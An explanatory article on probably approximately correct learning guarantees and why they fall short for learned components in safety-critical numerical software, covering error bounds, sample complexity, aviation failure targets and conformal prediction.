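# Probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees and their limits for safety-critical numerical software

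## Numerical software, learned components and what safety demands

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee is a machine learning theorem about a model fitted to randomly drawn examples. Under the theorem's assumptions, the model will, with high probability, have a small average error on further examples from the same source.

Engineers and scientists now put fitted models inside programs that used to contain only hand-written arithmetic, including ones that keep aircraft apart, forecast the weather and simulate materials. A mistake in such a program can kill people or spoil a scientific result. The hand-written arithmetic came with a different kind of guarantee from PAC, and whether a PAC guarantee can replace it depends on what each covers. Even a function as simple as the sine shows the difference.

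### Numerical routines and their error bounds

A numerical routine is code that approximates a mathematical quantity, such as the sine of an angle or the pressure in a pipe a tenth of a second from now. It has to approximate because a processor cannot finish an infinite sum or store most real numbers exactly. Stopping an infinite process after finitely many steps causes truncation error, and keeping only a fixed number of digits of each intermediate result causes rounding error. Numerical analysts try to prove a bound on the combined error that holds for every input in a stated domain. Anyone who calls the routine inside that domain can then rely on the bound without knowing how often each input occurs.

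Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems*, work through a small case in an appendix. Two imaginary programmers have to write a sine function. Programmer A starts from the Taylor series

sin x = x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9! − …

and keeps the five terms shown. No derivative of the sine ever exceeds 1 in size, and the series has no x¹⁰ term, so by Taylor's theorem the five-term sum s(x) satisfies

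|sin x − s(x)| ≤ |x|¹¹ / 11!

for every real x, where 11! is 39,916,800. The bound is tiny near zero and then grows very fast:

| Input x | True sine | Five-term sum | Actual error | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π | 0 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 | 0.0074 |
| 6 | −0.279 | 7.029 | 7.31 | 9.09 |
| 4π | 0 | about 14,000 | about 14,000 | about 31,000 |

Programmer A notices the error when testing x = 6, since the result is 7.029 and no sine can be that large. A traces it to the x⁹/9! term, which outweighs the others, and the formula for the bound confirms that larger inputs will be worse. Because the sine repeats every 2π, A can subtract the nearest whole multiple of 2π to move any input into [−π, π]. The error there never exceeds 0.0074, so this bound covers every real number. If 0.0074 is too large, adding two more terms reduces the bound to about 0.00002.

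That argument holds for real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits, and Tambon and colleagues leave the resulting errors out of their bound. These errors matter most in the subtraction that produces the reduced input. In the usual double precision, the stored value of π is wrong by about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so even with no further rounding the reduced input is off by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ times x. This error is negligible at x = 1,000, but at x = 10¹⁶ it reaches 0.4 and makes the computed sine useless. Intel's *The Difference Between x87 Instructions FSIN, FCOS, FSINCOS, and FPTAN* (2016) describes the same limit in the company's own hardware, where the built-in sine instruction uses a 68-bit approximation of π and so approximates the true sine only on a limited domain. Lim and Nagarakatte (2021) list the other places where rounding enters,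 in evaluating the polynomial and in converting the reduced result into the result for the original input.

Specialists have nonetheless strengthened the guarantee considerably. The strictest version, correct rounding, requires a routine to return exactly the true value rounded once. For the sine, proving this for every input requires finding the inputs whose true sine lies closest to the boundary between two roundings. Lefèvre, Ly and Zimmermann, in *Computing hard-to-round cases of sin, cos, tan in double precision*, completed that search for a format with up to 2⁶⁴ inputs; the sine took under two weeks on up to 16 large servers. They see no remaining obstacle to requiring correct rounding of the common one-variable functions in the 2029 revision of the floating-point standard. Harrison (2000), in *Formal verification of floating point trigonometric functions*, instead formally verified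 the sine and cosine algorithms of an Intel processor, including range reduction.

The code can still be wrong. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the inverse hyperbolic cosine in musl, a widely used C library, returns about 8.2 for one input near −2.5 million. The function has no real value there, so the correct result is the special marker "not a number". Because everyone accepts the specification, this single input proves the code wrong, and the maintainers know what it should have returned.

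### The same function, learned from examples

Programmer B has no formula, so B collects a training sample, a list of pairs (x, sin x) with x drawn uniformly from [−4π, 4π], and fits a small neural network to it. The network is a learned component, a part of a program whose input-output behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules.

Before training, B chooses a hypothesis class and a loss function. The hypothesis class is the set of functions from which the learning method picks its model. Here it contains every function that a network of the chosen shape can compute with some setting of its numerical parameters. The loss function scores how bad a single prediction is. B uses the squared difference between the network's output and the true sine, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the mean loss over the sample.

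How good is the finished model h as an approximation to the true function f? There are two ways to measure it:

- average error: the expected value of loss(h(x), f(x)) when x comes from a stated distribution;
- uniform error: the largest value of |h(x) − f(x)| over all x in a stated domain.

The maximum and average error can be far apart even for a well-behaved routine. On [−π, π], programmer A's bound peaks at 0.0074 but averages 0.0006 over evenly spread inputs, about a twelfth of the peak, because the polynomial is poor only near the ends of the interval. A can quote either figure. Programmer B is in a weaker position because most theoretical bounds in machine learning limit the average error and not the error for a particular x, as Tambon and colleagues point out.

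B therefore trains ten networks independently on the same sample and uses their disagreement at x as a substitute warning sign. On fresh data, the disagreement tends to be larger where the error is larger. However, no theory determines how much disagreement should lead B to reject an answer, and all ten networks can agree on a wrong one. Debugging is also harder, because when a network returns a value above 1, B cannot find the cause by inspecting its weights. The sample contains no points beyond 4π, so B's only remaining remedy there is to refuse the input.

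The comparison is somewhat unfair to B, and Tambon and colleagues admit to exaggerating it. They assume B doesn't know that the sine is periodic. With that knowledge, B could put A's range reduction in front of the network. B could do better still in single precision, where a function of one variable has at most 2³² inputs, which Lefèvre and colleagues remark is few enough to check one by one. B could then measure the uniform error by comparing the network with a trusted sine on every input, so a learned component can have a uniform bound. But people seldom use learning on problems like this one. Learning is attractive when the input has many dimensions and little is known about the target. Exhaustive checking is then hopeless (five single-precision inputs make 2¹⁶⁰ combinations), and there may be no trusted reference to check against.

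### Surrogates in use

Many learned components in technical software are surrogates, which imitate a slower numerical simulation or solver. The designers of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, computed a very large table of scores for possible manoeuvres, and researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in a fraction of the memory.

Weather forecasting is a larger example. A conventional model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves the equations of fluid motion step by step in time on a supercomputer. A neural weather model learns from decades of reconstructed past weather to predict the atmosphere's state some hours ahead from its present state. It repeats that step to produce a forecast for many days ahead in minutes.

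Chemists and materials scientists face a similar problem when they simulate a material, because they need the force on each atom at every one of perhaps millions of time steps. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces, but their computing time rises steeply with the number of atoms. Researchers therefore fit a learned interatomic potential to many such calculations on small groups of atoms, then use it in simulations far too large for the quantum calculation. Each predicted force affects where the atoms move next, and therefore the potential's next input.

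### Correct code and correct applications

For scientific programs of this size, a bound on one routine covers only part of what correctness requires. *Correctness in Scientific Computing* (Gokhale, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2023), the report of a June 2023 workshop held by the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, distinguishes two levels of correctness. Program-level correctness requires that the code has no deadlocks or uncoordinated access to shared memory, handles floating-point exceptions, keeps approximation errors within acceptable bounds and produces outputs that satisfy the stated assertions, and that the compiler has not changed its meaning. Application-level correctness requires that the whole computation fulfils its scientific purpose, that another group can reproduce it, and that its results stay consistent when it runs at a much larger scale. A program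 can fail at this level even without any rounding error, because its model of nature can be wrong. The tests for application-level correctness often come from the science. For example, a simulated chemical reaction should conserve mass and energy and eventually stabilize.

Improving a single operation can cause problems for the whole program. Gokhale and colleagues describe how a compiler began to use an instruction that computes a·b + c with one rounding instead of two. This made the individual calculation more accurate but changed the behaviour of a climate model, and finding the cause took months. The model's developers now rely on ensemble consistency tests, which check whether the main patterns in the simulated climate stay within acceptable limits.

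With a surrogate, almost all of the burden moves to the application level. A neural network runs a fixed list of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The code for these can be free of deadlocks, exceptions and compiler faults while the function it computes is wrong by any amount. An assertion about inputs and outputs would catch the error, but developers who turn to learning lack a complete assertion. Gokhale and colleagues therefore ask for caution with simulations that mix conventional and learned parts. They also suggest the reverse, using a surrogate to check conventional code. Errors in the surrogate are much less serious there, since they lead to an investigation or a missed bug and the conventional result still stands.

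### Safety-critical systems and tolerable failure

A system is safety-critical if its failure can cause death or serious injury, severe damage to equipment or harm to the environment. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats safety as a matter of degree. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. Many industrial standards express how much safety is required as a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might be level 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls level 4.

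Civil aviation uses explicit numbers. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies airliners in the United States, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) ties the permitted frequency of a failure condition to its severity:

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly smaller safety margins | about 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
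| Hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure, one in a billion, dates from the 1960s, when the British regulator was preparing to certify Concorde. The regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed under it have had an acceptable record, but warns against using it alone. A design must also ensure that no single failure leads to catastrophe, and a calculated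 probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough to accept a failure condition that experience indicates can occur.

The figure applies to hazards that engineers can control statistically, such as worn or broken parts. The FAA handles mistakes in design and software differently. Exhaustive testing may find these mistakes in a simple system but cannot in a complex one, so the manufacturer of a complex system may instead follow a disciplined development process. This involves writing down all the requirements, confirming that they are complete and correct, and verifying the design against them, with more rigour when the possible failure is more severe.

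A learned component fits badly into either scheme. A finished network normally gives the same wrong answer to the same input every time, so its errors are not random breakdowns. It is also not derived from written requirements. Tambon and colleagues observe that its specification has to cover the training data and the learning process as well as the code, which the established standards were not designed for.

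An error rate for a learned component usually counts errors per input, whereas the aviation figure counts failures per hour. If a component answers once a second and any wrong answer would be catastrophic, 10⁻⁹ per hour works out to about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per answer, a rate far too low to confirm by running the component and counting failures. The National Academies compare 10⁻⁹ with a 5 percent error rate on a well-known image-recognition test and judge the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The comparison is loose because the 5 percent is an old benchmark figure, it is measured per picture rather than per hour, and a well-designed vehicle does not crash whenever it misreads one picture. Backup systems can relax the demand on any one component, but only if somebody knows how often that component errs and on which inputs.

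A low loss on the training data does not provide that knowledge. The National Academies acknowledge that statistical theorems bound the loss on new inputs, but say the theorems "make assumptions that are violated in practice".

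## The PAC definition and how its bounds are proved

Theorems that bound a model's loss on new inputs have two origins. Around 1970, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out how closely frequencies in a random sample match the true probabilities of many events at once. In 1984, Leslie Valiant asked which tasks a machine can learn in a feasible number of steps. The modern PAC definition combines both ideas. It is simplest for components with a yes-or-no output, such as one that predicts whether a solver will converge on a given input, and most of the proofs carry over to numerical outputs with small changes.

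### Valiant's definition

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, wanted to do for learning what computability theory had done for mechanical calculation. In his model an unknown program f outputs 1 on the inputs that belong to some concept. A learning algorithm can get information about f in two ways. It can request a random input on which f outputs 1, drawn from an arbitrary distribution D, or it can submit an input of its own and find out whether f outputs 1 there. A class of programs is learnable if there is a single algorithm that does the following for every f in the class and every such D:

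- with probability at least 1 − 1/h, it produces a program g in the class that never outputs 1 where f does not, and that misses at most a fraction 1/h of the inputs drawn from D;
- it runs in time polynomial in h, in the size of f and in the number of input variables.

The user chooses h, and a larger h makes the requirement stricter. Valiant remarked that two separate numbers would be more precise than using h in both places, and later writers use ε for the tolerated error and δ for the tolerated probability of failure.

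An example with an urn of marbles shows why such a guarantee can hold for every D. Suppose the urn contains ten types of marble in unknown proportions, and we want a sample in which the missing types make up at most 1 percent of the marbles in the urn. Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough for S types. With S = 10 and h = 100, about 2,900 draws give a probability of success above 99 percent. This holds whatever the proportions are, because a type that is likely to be missing from the sample is rare and so accounts for few of the marbles.

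The limit on running time was essential to Valiant's question. With t yes-or-no variables there are 2ᵗ possible inputs, and an algorithm with unlimited time could ask about all of them. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) points out that every class would then be learnable. Valiant also had evidence from cryptography that the limit makes some classes unlearnable. A good cipher with a fixed secret key is quick to compute, but an attacker who sees the encryptions of any messages they choose cannot feasibly find a program that approximates it. If such ciphers exist, some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn.

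### The modern definition

What people now call PAC learning differs from Valiant's model. The algorithm receives both positive and negative examples, cannot submit inputs of its own, and may err in both directions. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give the version that most textbooks follow. A hypothesis class H is PAC learnable if there exist a learning algorithm A and a function m(ε, δ) such that

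- for every ε and δ between 0 and 1,
- for every distribution D over the inputs,
- and for every target function f in H,

when A receives at least m(ε, δ) examples (x, f(x)) with the inputs drawn i.i.d. from D, then with probability at least 1 − δ it outputs a function h whose average error is at most ε. The abbreviation i.i.d. stands for independent and identically distributed, meaning that each input is a separate draw from the same D. For yes-or-no outputs, the average error is simply the probability that h(x) ≠ f(x) for a new x from D. Valiant's requirement adds that m and the running time must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David leave running time out of the basic definition and treat it separately.

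The definition introduces the algorithm and the sample size before D and f, so neither may depend on them. If they came after, every class would satisfy the definition trivially, because each target could have its own algorithm that ignores the data and outputs f. This order lets a developer compute the sample size from ε, δ and H alone, before collecting any data, but the sample must be large enough for the worst D. The introductory essay *VC Theory Overview* mentions that some classes are learnable when D is uniform but not in general.

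The modern definition also dropped Valiant's ban on false positives, which a safety-critical component would need if its job were to declare manoeuvres safe. A component that should accept every 50-bit input except possibly one is easy to learn under the modern definition. If the exceptional input is in the sample, the algorithm can identify it; if not, the algorithm accepts everything, and its average error is probably tiny. Under Valiant's definition, a single wrong acceptance counts as failure, and finding the exceptional input could take about 2⁵⁰ queries. Hanneke and colleagues use classes of this kind to prove that Valiant's model is strictly harder than PAC learning.

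### Why every finite class is learnable

Suppose H is finite and contains the target f. The algorithm returns any function in H that agrees with f on the whole sample. Call a function in H bad if its average error exceeds ε. The proof shows that a large sample probably rules out every bad function, so that whatever the algorithm returns is good. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, need only a few lines for it:

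1. Fix one bad function before drawing the sample. A random input from D exposes it with probability greater than ε, so it survives one example with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so the survival probabilities multiply. The bad function survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−εm).
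4. This is at most δ as soon as

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Steps 1 and 2 both use the i.i.d. assumption. In step 1, the sample must come from the same D that defines the average error; otherwise a bad function may be unlikely to fail on it. Step 2 uses independence to raise the probability of surviving one example to the m-th power. Without independence, the bound can fail completely. If the sample is one random input copied m times, a bad function can survive with probability close to 1 − ε, however large m is. Successive time steps of a simulation can be nearly identical, which comes close to this case.

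An exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book slightly relaxes the assumption by letting each example come from its own distribution, with the draws still independent. The same bound then holds for the average error under the mean of those distributions. The source can therefore drift during data collection, but the guarantee covers only the mixture of distributions that the developers sampled.

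The fixed hypothesis class matters in steps 1 and 3. The calculation in step 1 is valid only for a function chosen before the draw, whereas the algorithm picks its function for agreeing with the sample. Step 3 therefore covers every function that the algorithm could have picked, so the list must be complete before anyone sees the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show what can go wrong otherwise, using a function that memorises the positive examples and answers "no" everywhere else. It fits every sample perfectly, but if inputs are continuous and half of them should get "yes", its average error is 50 percent. If developers look at the data, change the shape of their network and fit it again to the same data, |H| has to count every function that the whole procedure could have produced.

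For a concrete case, take a network with 10,000 weights of eight bits each. There are at most 2^80,000 settings of the weights, so ln|H| is at most 80,000 × ln 2, or about 55,452. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001,

m ≥ (55,452 + 6.9) / 0.01 ≈ 5.5 million examples.

Nearly all of this comes from the size of the class. Reducing δ from one in a thousand to one in a billion adds only about 1,400 examples, whereas halving ε doubles the total. (What these sample sizes mean for the networks people really use is a separate matter.)

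The same formula gives the number of examples that are enough for learning, but not the computation needed to find a function that fits them. For example, a cipher with a 128-bit key belongs to a class of 2¹²⁸ functions, one for each key. With about 9,600 examples of a single output bit, any key that fits them will predict that bit with 99 percent accuracy, at δ = 0.001. However, nobody knows a feasible way to find such a key.

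### When no hypothesis is perfect

The proof above assumed that some setting of the weights reproduces the target exactly. This is seldom true of a surrogate, since a small network cannot match a large simulation everywhere, and it is not true of noisy measurements at all. Agnostic PAC learning, which David Haussler formalised in 1992, drops the assumption. D now generates pairs (x, y), so the same input can occur with different outputs, and the requirement becomes relative. With probability at least 1 − δ,

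average error of h ≤ lowest average error in H + ε.

ε now bounds how far the learned function's error can exceed that of the best function in the class, which may itself have a large error. The usual algorithm is empirical risk minimisation, which returns the function with the smallest error on the sample.

This changes how much data the algorithm needs. When some function in H is perfect, the algorithm can reject a candidate after a single mistake. A function that errs on 1 percent of inputs has less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 500 examples without a mistake. When every function errs sometimes, the algorithm has to compare error rates, and may need to tell 49 percent from 50 percent. The observed rate in m examples typically differs from the true rate by about 0.5/√m. Reducing that difference to half a percentage point takes about 10,000 examples, and halving it takes four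 times as many, so the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

Hoeffding's inequality makes the argument exact. For one function fixed in advance, with a loss that always lies between 0 and 1 and an i.i.d. sample,

Pr[ |sample error − average error| > ε ] ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

Apply this with ε/2 in place of ε and use the union bound over H as before. With high probability, the sample error of every function in H is then within ε/2 of its average error. The function with the smallest sample error has an average error at most ε/2 above that sample error. Its sample error is no larger than that of the truly best function, which in turn is at most ε/2 above the best function's average error. Adding the two halves gives ε, and the sample size is

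m ≥ 2·ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

For the network with 10,000 eight-bit weights, this is about 1.1 billion examples instead of 5.5 million. Hoeffding's inequality again requires i.i.d. draws and a function chosen beforehand, and the union bound again requires a complete list of functions.

In learning theory, a class H has uniform convergence when the sample errors of all its functions approach their average errors together. "Uniform" refers to the functions in H, not to uniform error (the largest error over all inputs), so a class can have uniform convergence while each of its functions is badly wrong at some input.

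### VC dimension

The number of functions in H is a crude measure of its complexity. Storing the same network's weights in 64 bits instead of eight would raise the first bound from 5.5 million to 44 million examples, although the network would compute nearly the same functions. If the weights were real numbers, both H and the bound would be infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a better measure, based on how many different ways the functions in H can label a finite set of inputs.

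Suppose a solver converges only when one of its settings lies between two unknown limits. The natural hypothesis class is the infinite set of intervals on the real line, each defining a function that outputs "yes" inside the interval and "no" outside. Intervals can produce all four labelings of two settings x₁ < x₂, because an interval can contain both points, only the left one, only the right one, or neither. With three settings, no interval can produce "yes, no, yes", because an interval that contains the outer points also contains the middle one.

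A class shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every possible labelling of that set. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set that it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. Intervals have VC dimension 2. Half-planes, which label the points on one side of a straight line "yes", have VC dimension 3, and half-spaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1. A class needs at least 2ᵈ functions to shatter d inputs, so a finite class H has VC dimension at most log₂|H|.

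The VC dimension can be far below that upper bound. Blumer and colleagues give the example of the yes-or-no functions of n binary variables that a half-space can represent. For this class, ln|H| grows like n², but the VC dimension is at most n + 1. The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but not always. The functions that output "yes" when sin(θx) is positive have only one parameter, θ, and their VC dimension is infinite.

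Once m exceeds the VC dimension d, the number of labellings grows much more slowly than 2ᵐ. On 20 distinct inputs, intervals produce only 211 of the 1,048,576 possible labellings. By Sauer's lemma, any class of VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)ᵈ labellings of m inputs when m > d + 1, where e is 2.718….

The proof for infinite classes uses this count in place of |H|. A function's average error depends on the whole domain, where H can behave in infinitely many ways, so the proof introduces a second, hypothetical sample of m examples. If a function does much better on the real sample than its average error warrants, it will probably do worse on the hypothetical one. Only 2m inputs now matter, and H can label them in at most (2em/d)ᵈ ways. Since all 2m examples are i.i.d., swapping an example with its partner in the other sample changes no probabilities. A fair coin toss can therefore decide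 which example in each pair goes in which sample, and by Hoeffding's inequality a large imbalance in mistakes is very unlikely for any one labelling. A union bound over the labellings completes the argument. This proof needs i.i.d. data for the swap and a class fixed in advance for the count of labellings.

### Which classes are learnable, and from how many examples

For yes-or-no outputs, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The same condition decides whether it is agnostically learnable and whether empirical risk minimisation succeeds. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. Apart from constant factors, the sample sizes are:

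| Case | Enough for empirical risk minimisation | Necessary for any method |
|---|---|---|
| Some function in H is perfect | (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε | (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε |
| No function need be perfect | (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² | (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² |

Blumer and colleagues give explicit constants for the case where the class contains a perfect function. For intervals with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, their general formula requires about 16,600 examples. A direct proof shows that about 1,500 are enough, because errors can occur only at the two ends of the interval. The general formula can therefore overstate the requirement roughly tenfold, even for one of the simplest classes.

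The lower bounds come from the labels that a sample leaves open. Suppose two functions in H agree on one input and disagree on another, and D gives the second input probability ε and the first all the rest. A sample of m examples misses the second input with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, and then no method can tell which function is the target. This produces the term ln(1/δ)/ε. The dependence on d comes from shattered sets. If H shatters 2m inputs and D is uniform on them, a sample of m examples shows the labels of at most half, and every labelling of the others is consistent with some function in H. For any algorithm there is then a target in H on which its average error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. If the VC dimension is infinite, this happens at every m, so no sample size is enough. (The argument is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem.)

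Some classes with infinite VC dimension can still be learned in practice. The class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension, so no single sample size works for every target. Blumer and colleagues show that a practical algorithm exists if the sample size may grow with the number of intervals in the target. The strict definition does not allow this, because the developer would need to know something about the target to fix the sample size in advance.

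Recent work has closed the gap of ln(1/ε) in the first row of the table. No method that always returns a member of H can close it in general, so the optimal methods take votes. Steve Hanneke found the first one in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), and Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that a vote among three functions is enough, each fitted to a third of the sample. For the agnostic case, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a method whose excess error is at most a constant times

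√(L*·(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m,

where L* is the lowest average error in H. When L* is zero only the second term remains and the sample size grows as 1/ε. When L* is well above zero the first term dominates and the growth is 1/ε². These results settle how the sample size must grow, but their constants are enormous. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's bound has a factor of 10⁷, so for the interval example it asks for about 9 billion examples where the older formula asks for 16,600.

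### Numerical outputs

A surrogate usually returns a number, such as a force or a temperature, so its predictions can be wrong by different amounts. The average error is then the expected value of a loss, such as programmer B's squared difference. The agnostic proof for finite classes otherwise stays the same, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to any bounded loss. If the loss ranges from a to b instead of from 0 to 1, the required sample size is multiplied by (b − a)².

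The VC dimension is defined for functions that output binary labels, so infinite classes of real-valued functions need a substitute, such as the pseudo-dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can shatter, in the following sense. Each input can be assigned a threshold so that, for every pattern of "above" and "below", some function in the class lies above and below the thresholds in that pattern. Straight lines y = ax + b have pseudo-dimension 2 because a line can pass above or below two thresholds in all four ways, but for any three thresholds, at least one pattern is impossible. For bounded losses, the sample size is again proportional to the dimension divided by ε², up to a logarithmic factor.

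Rademacher complexity instead measures how well a class can match pure noise. Toss a coin for each example i in the sample to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1. Then find the function in H whose losses line up best with the signs, and average the result over all tosses and samples:

Rₘ = expected value of max over h in H of (1/m)·Σ σᵢ·loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

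average error ≤ sample error + 2Rₘ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

The random signs come from the swapping argument, because exchanging an example with its partner in the imaginary sample reverses the sign of the difference in their losses. The proof therefore still requires the i.i.d. assumption and a fixed class. Rₘ has the advantage of depending on the actual distribution D, so it can be much smaller than a bound that has to cover the worst D, and developers can estimate it from the sample.

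All of these bounds for numerical outputs assume a ceiling on the loss, but squared error has no built-in ceiling. A surrogate could be exact except on one input in a million, where its squared error is a million. Its average squared error would be 1, but 99 percent of samples of 10,000 examples would contain no such input and have a sample error of zero. To apply the theorems, developers have to prove that both the true and the predicted values stay within known limits, assume that large errors are sufficiently rare, or cap the loss at some value. If they cap the loss, the guarantee covers the capped loss, in which all errors above the cap count the same.

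## What a PAC guarantee asserts and what it leaves unsaid

A PAC guarantee limits the trained model's average error to ε, or to ε above that of the best model in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training sample. If δ is 0.001, at least 99.9 percent of sample draws produce a model that meets this bound. This does not mean that the finished model is 99.9 percent certain to give accurate answers, because the bound applies to the average error over inputs and does not guarantee accuracy on each one.

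### What δ measures

If a thousand teams each drew their own training sample from the same source and ran the same algorithm with δ = 0.001, on average at most one would end up with a model whose average error exceeds ε. Once a team has trained its model, that model's average error is fixed, so δ no longer describes anything random. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, therefore warns that such guarantees concern the reliability of a method before sampling. Strictly, they imply nothing about the particular model the method selected, except that a reliable method selected it.

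Drawing a conclusion about that model takes a further step. In a 2025 sequel with the same main title, Sterkenburg describes two candidates for this step, named after the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman. In Fisher's, either the error on the sample is close to the true average error or something exceptional has happened, and it is reasonable to rule out the exceptional. Neyman's concerns behaviour, in that a developer who always acts on such guarantees will go wrong in only a small fraction of cases in the long run.

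Neyman's argument suits an organisation that trains many components independently. It is less reassuring for a manufacturer that trains one network and installs it in 5,000 aircraft. Because every aircraft gets the same network, a δ of 0.001 means that before training there was a chance of up to 0.1 percent that all 5,000 would get a bad one. It does not mean that about five aircraft will get a bad network.

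Fisher's step can go wrong when good models are rare. Suppose one candidate model in a thousand is perfect and the others err on 1 percent of inputs. A candidate passes the developers' test if it makes no mistakes on 690 random examples. A model with a 1 percent error rate passes less than once in a thousand attempts. Out of a million candidates, all 1,000 perfect ones pass, and so do about 970 of the 999,000 others. Almost half of the models that pass are therefore bad, even though the test's guarantee holds.

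The same can happen in training. If the correct outputs are coin tosses that no input helps to predict, every model is wrong half the time. Only an unlucky sample can then produce a sample error near zero, so the bound has certainly failed whenever the sample error is that low.

### Confidence intervals and Bayesian posteriors

The test in the example used a held-out test set, which the developers kept out of training and used only to measure the finished model. Such a test gives a confidence interval for the model's average error. It needs far fewer examples than a PAC bound because it concerns one fixed function instead of every function in the class. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 38,000 examples are enough to measure an error rate to within one percentage point with δ = 0.001, whereas the agnostic bound for the network with 10,000 eight-bit weights required 1.1 billion. However, the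 PAC bound is available before training, and it also limits how far the model's error can be from the lowest in its class. The interpretation of δ is the same in both cases because, as Sterkenburg notes, a bound from a test set is still a statement about the procedure.

The figure of "almost half", by contrast, is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that a model is bad given the test result. Calculating it requires a prior, here the assumption that one candidate in a thousand is perfect. If half of all candidates were perfect, a model that passed the same test would have only about a 0.1 percent chance of being bad. A certifier would want the posterior but will seldom know the prior. PAC theory needs no prior because its bounds cover the worst case. *VC Theory Overview* proposes partly returning to the Bayesian approach by placing a probability distribution on the target functions, so that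 functions never encountered in practice no longer determine the result.

### What ε leaves open

Suppose two surrogates predict the pressure in a cooling pipe, and the loss is the absolute error in bar. Surrogate P is wrong by 0.01 bar on every input. Surrogate Q is exact except during leaks, when steam mixes with the water and Q is wrong by 10 bar. Leaks make up 0.1 percent of the inputs. Both surrogates therefore have an average error of 0.01 bar, and a guarantee with ε = 0.01 bar holds for both.

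The value of ε also does not determine when the errors occur. If the plant queries Q once a second, an error rate of 0.1 percent amounts to nearly nine hours of wrong answers a year. Taking the median of three successive answers would remove almost all of these errors if they were scattered through the year, but it would not help if they all occurred during a single nine-hour leak. The loss ignores the sign of the error, so an overestimate that triggers a needless alarm counts the same as an underestimate that lets the pipe burst.

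### Conformal prediction

A natural remedy is to attach an interval to each answer. Conformal prediction does this without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a widely used version, split conformal prediction. The user chooses a tolerated failure rate α, such as 5 percent, and then proceeds as follows:

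1. Divide the examples into two parts and fit a model μ to the first part.
2. For each of the n₁ examples in the second part, record the size of the model's error, |y − μ(x)|.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and call the one in position (1 − α)(n₁ + 1), rounded up, q.
4. For a new input x, return the interval from μ(x) − q to μ(x) + q.

With 999 examples in the second part and α = 0.05, q is the 950th smallest error. Because a new example comes from the same source as those 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. If it takes one of the lowest 950 places, it is no larger than q and the interval contains the true value, so the coverage is at least 95 percent.

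The argument does not depend on any property of μ, so it holds for a neural network of any size and even for a very inaccurate model, though that model's intervals will be wide. The examples need only be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, which is a slightly weaker condition than i.i.d. Exchangeability fails when the source of the inputs changes, although reweighted versions of the method can correct for some changes.

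The coverage is marginal, meaning the 95 percent is an average over new inputs and over the data used to build the interval. Barber and colleagues give the example of a clinic whose predictions are right for 95 percent of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Surrogate Q has the same problem. Nearly all of its 999 recorded errors are zero, so q is zero and each interval shrinks to a single point. These intervals are correct for 99.9 percent of inputs, but during a leak every one of them misses by 10 bar.

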